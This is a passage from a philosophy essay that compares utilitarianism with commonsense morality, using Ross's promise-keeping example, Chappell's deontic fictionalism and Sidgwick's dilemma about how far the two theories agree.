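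Nagel's reply is persuasive against the claim that psychology can settle the matter, but Greene and Singer still have a good argument against one part of our reaction. If people object less when a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor than when someone pushes him, physical contact is affecting their judgment, and few philosophers think that contact matters in itself. This doesn't explain away the belief that a surgeon may not secretly kill a patient, which many people still hold after years of careful thought. Concern for other people's happiness presumably has evolutionary origins too, perhaps in the care of children. A utilitarian can answer that evolution would not have made us care equally about strangers, so reason must have led us to do so, but a defender of rights can say the same about respecting strangers' rights.

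Utilitarians who defend ordinary morality indirectly seem to need to call our intuitions reliable and yet dismiss them as evidence, and they can consistently do both. Fear of heights is a good guide to danger, but someone on the glass floor of a tower who knows that the glass will hold has no reason to treat their fear as evidence that they will fall. Similarly, horror at killing patients may reliably indicate which acts do harm, even if we learn nothing new from it about a case whose results we already know in full.

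However, people who condemn the surgeon in that case think the killing is wrong even though they accept that the five will live and that nobody will find out, so they aren't predicting a bad result. Even if their horror is usually a good guide to consequences, it could also be a response to the patient's claim not to be killed. Respect for such claims may help make cooperation possible, and that usefulness could explain why people learned to recognise them.

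A utilitarian who dismisses these intuitions also can't cite the agreement as support for utilitarianism. If our judgment about the surgeon is no evidence about what makes acts right when it conflicts with utilitarianism, it is hard to see why similar judgments should be evidence when they agree with it. Greene and Singer can avoid this problem if they have a specific reason to distrust the conflicting judgments. They have one for our reaction to pushing, but they need another for ordinary beliefs about promises, because breaking a promise need not involve physical contact.

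### A promise worth 1,000 units

Ross's best-known argument is about promises. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, observed that when an ordinary man keeps a promise, he usually does so because he made it, without thinking about the future. Ross granted that we should break a trivial promise to help people in a serious accident. But he thought this was because the duty to relieve distress is more pressing then, not because we should always do whatever produces the most good.

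Suppose I can keep a promise to Alan, which would give him 1,000 units of good, or do something else that would give Beth 1,001. I have promised Beth nothing, and all other effects are equal. Utilitarianism implies that I should help Beth. Ross thought that most of us would disagree, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise. He gave the same answer if the 1,001 units would go to Alan himself. If I promised to do Alan a particular service, I can't substitute another just because it would benefit him slightly more.

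Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal, since keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking one weakens it. Suppose keeping the promise adds 5 units of good through increased trust, and breaking it destroys 10. Keeping it then produces 1,005 units and breaking it only 991, so the utilitarian agrees with Ross. But if we raise Beth's benefit to 1,016, breaking the promise produces 1,006 units after subtracting the lost trust. That is one more than keeping it, so the utilitarian must again favour Beth. Counting effects on trust raises the benefit needed to justify breaking the promise on utilitarian grounds, but a large enough benefit will always justify it, even if the total gain is only one unit. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise that he can still keep before he dies. Neither keeping it nor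 breaking it could affect public trust, but Ross denied that this cancels the duty.

No real person can tell 1,000 units of well-being from 1,001, or even from 1,016. A sensible utilitarian would therefore keep the promise unless breaking it had a large and obvious advantage, which is very close to Ross's advice. But this agreement would not have satisfied Ross, who wrote that if right acts also produce the most good, that is "interesting but not morally important".

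We can see why by asking to whom I owe a promise. Suppose I have promised to drive you to a hospital appointment. I arrive on time, but explain that I came because broken promises damage public trust. You get your lift, but you thought I owed it to you. On the ordinary view, you can release me from the promise because the claim is yours to give up. For a utilitarian, your releasing me matters only for its effects, such as showing that you no longer need the lift. If I break the promise in an emergency, I owe you an apology on the ordinary view, whereas a utilitarian apologises if it will do some good.

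A difference in reasons can affect what people do after the original choice. A utilitarian will usually find it useful to apologise and to treat people as able to release others from promises, so the theories may agree about those actions too. But a defender of promises will still think the utilitarian has misunderstood why the person who received the promise matters. A consequentialist who counted a broken promise as bad in itself could come closer to Ross, but a utilitarian can't do this because utilitarians count only well-being.

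### Protection that depends on the facts

People make a similar complaint about being sacrificed for others. Even if a utilitarian surgeon will never kill me for my organs, I may object that my safety depends on facts that could easily have been different, such as how hard it is to keep secrets in a hospital. A more extreme form of the complaint is that utilitarians have no objection in principle to slavery.

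Chappell (2023), in *Deontic Fictionalism*, replies that the slaves' suffering is the objection, and asks why anyone would think it insufficient. Other considerations could in principle outweigh this suffering, but moderate deontologists, who accept constraints that a great enough good can override, must admit the same about their own objections. Chappell suspects that critics who want a further reason are giving too little weight to the suffering itself.

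Chappell is right that both kinds of protection depend on the facts, but they do so in different ways. Suppose enslaving one person would reduce that person's well-being by 1,000 units and make life slightly cheaper for 1,001 others, who would gain one unit each. If there were no other effects, utilitarianism would favour it. A moderate deontologist might accept a terrible wrong to one person to prevent a catastrophe, but not to save many shoppers a little money. Real slavery causes far more suffering than its benefits could outweigh, so a utilitarian has overwhelming reason to oppose it. Still, the critic wants a protection that no number of trivial benefits to other people could outweigh.

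### Deontic fictionalism and strange cases

Chappell's main point is that people confuse which norms we should follow with why we should follow them. For example, Chappell wholeheartedly endorses the norm that we shouldn't violate rights even if we think doing so would be for the best, because people who follow it are likely to do more good than people who trust their own calculations. So a critic who values the norm doesn't have to reject utilitarianism to keep it.

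For people who find it hard to combine this norm with utilitarianism, Chappell suggests deontic fictionalism. Some Christians don't believe their religion is literally true but still take part in its rituals and affirm its teachings, with an unspoken "according to the fiction". Similarly, a deontic fictionalist says it is wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge, and behaves as if deontology were true, while believing that the reasons to behave this way lie in the consequences. Chappell prefers to accept the norm as useful, without pretence, but thinks the fiction is better than coming to believe deontology for practical reasons.

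Fictionalism shows how two people could follow the same rules and even use the same words about them. Fictionalism would not satisfy Ross, because a fictionalist who keeps a promise to me doesn't believe that I have a claim on them. People may also abandon a fiction when following it requires a large sacrifice. An audience frightened by a fire in a film won't run for the exit unless they think the cinema itself is on fire. In a comment on Chappell's essay, Geoffrey Miller guessed that fictionalism would protect most people from self-serving calculation better than an openly utilitarian attitude would. Chappell agreed that this is an open empirical question.

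In Chappell's view, the two theories hardly disagree about which norms to keep. This is plausible for norms against killing and stealing, but less so for norms about helping. Chappell says in a footnote that the fiction should ideally include more beneficence than ordinary deontology. That revised fiction would have different implications for the comfortably off donor than the morality most people hold.

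Chappell accepts that philosophers can invent hypothetical cases in which the theories conflict. But even if a reckless act happened to turn out well in such a case, a utilitarian could still criticise the person who did it. Hare likewise thought far-fetched cases were a poor guide to the principles we should live by, and both philosophers are surely right about this.

But if the theories differ mainly over *why* we should follow the norms, we need strange cases to test them. In ordinary life a hammer falls faster than a feather, and we need a vacuum to separate the effect of gravity from the effect of the air. The experiment is informative even though nobody lives in a vacuum. Killing patients normally causes fear and grief as well as violating any claim the patient has, so we have to imagine a case without most of the bad effects to see whether anything else matters. We may not imagine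 it very well, since perfect secrecy is hard to believe in, and that is a reason to treat our judgments about the case with caution but not to ignore them.

Chappell (2026) argues in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* that either consequentialism is correct, or morality is lamentable and people who care about one another have reason to coordinate against it. If a true moral norm made everyone worse off, for example, it seems we should want people to learn a different one. This argument challenges Ross, whose view requires us to keep some promises when we could do slightly more good by breaking them. But it doesn't show that his view is false, since we may have reason to regret a truth. The challenge is also weak if the two theories agree about nearly every real action, because we would then lose very little by following Ross.

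### Sidgwick's dilemma

Sidgwick saw that utilitarians could go too far in showing that their theory agrees with common sense. If the same actions were always right under both, he wrote, adopting utilitarianism would be "a matter of complete indifference" in practice. If the two differ on some actions, some of the original conflict remains. Sidgwick aimed to show only partial agreement, so that the change to utilitarianism would seem natural and still be worthwhile.

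Even if utilitarianism and commonsense morality agreed completely about what people should do now, the choice between them would matter more than Sidgwick allowed, because it could affect which rules people kept when circumstances changed. A utilitarian who agreed with every ordinary rule in 1874 would have had reason to revise some of them as contraception improved and it became possible to save lives cheaply abroad, whereas someone who thought the rules were binding in themselves might have kept them unchanged.

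Whether partial agreement avoids the other half of the dilemma depends on where the two theories disagree. Sometimes common sense is vague, or its rules conflict. Two siblings may agree that they should look after their elderly father but disagree about whether a job abroad excuses one of them. If a utilitarian settles the question by asking how each arrangement would affect everyone's well-being, neither sibling has to give up a firm belief. In such cases utilitarianism can develop ordinary morality without contradicting it, which is the sort of transition Sidgwick had in mind.

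Some commonsense rules, such as the ban on killing patients, are already clear and don't need utilitarianism to complete them. If the utilitarian surgeon refuses to kill a patient only because of the likely consequences, the theories agree about the act but still disagree about the patient's claim not to be killed. And if a utilitarian tells a parent to send their child's school fees to strangers, many people will think this contradicts ordinary morality rather than develops it.

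Sidgwick could defend some of these contradictions by explaining why common sense is unreliable about them. People naturally sympathise with those they know, which may explain why they underestimate what they owe to strangers. This gives an independent reason to revise ordinary views about charity while trusting those about killing. But the same explanation doesn't show that parents owe their children nothing special. Narrow sympathy may lead a mother to spend too much on her daughter even if being her mother is a reason to spend something.
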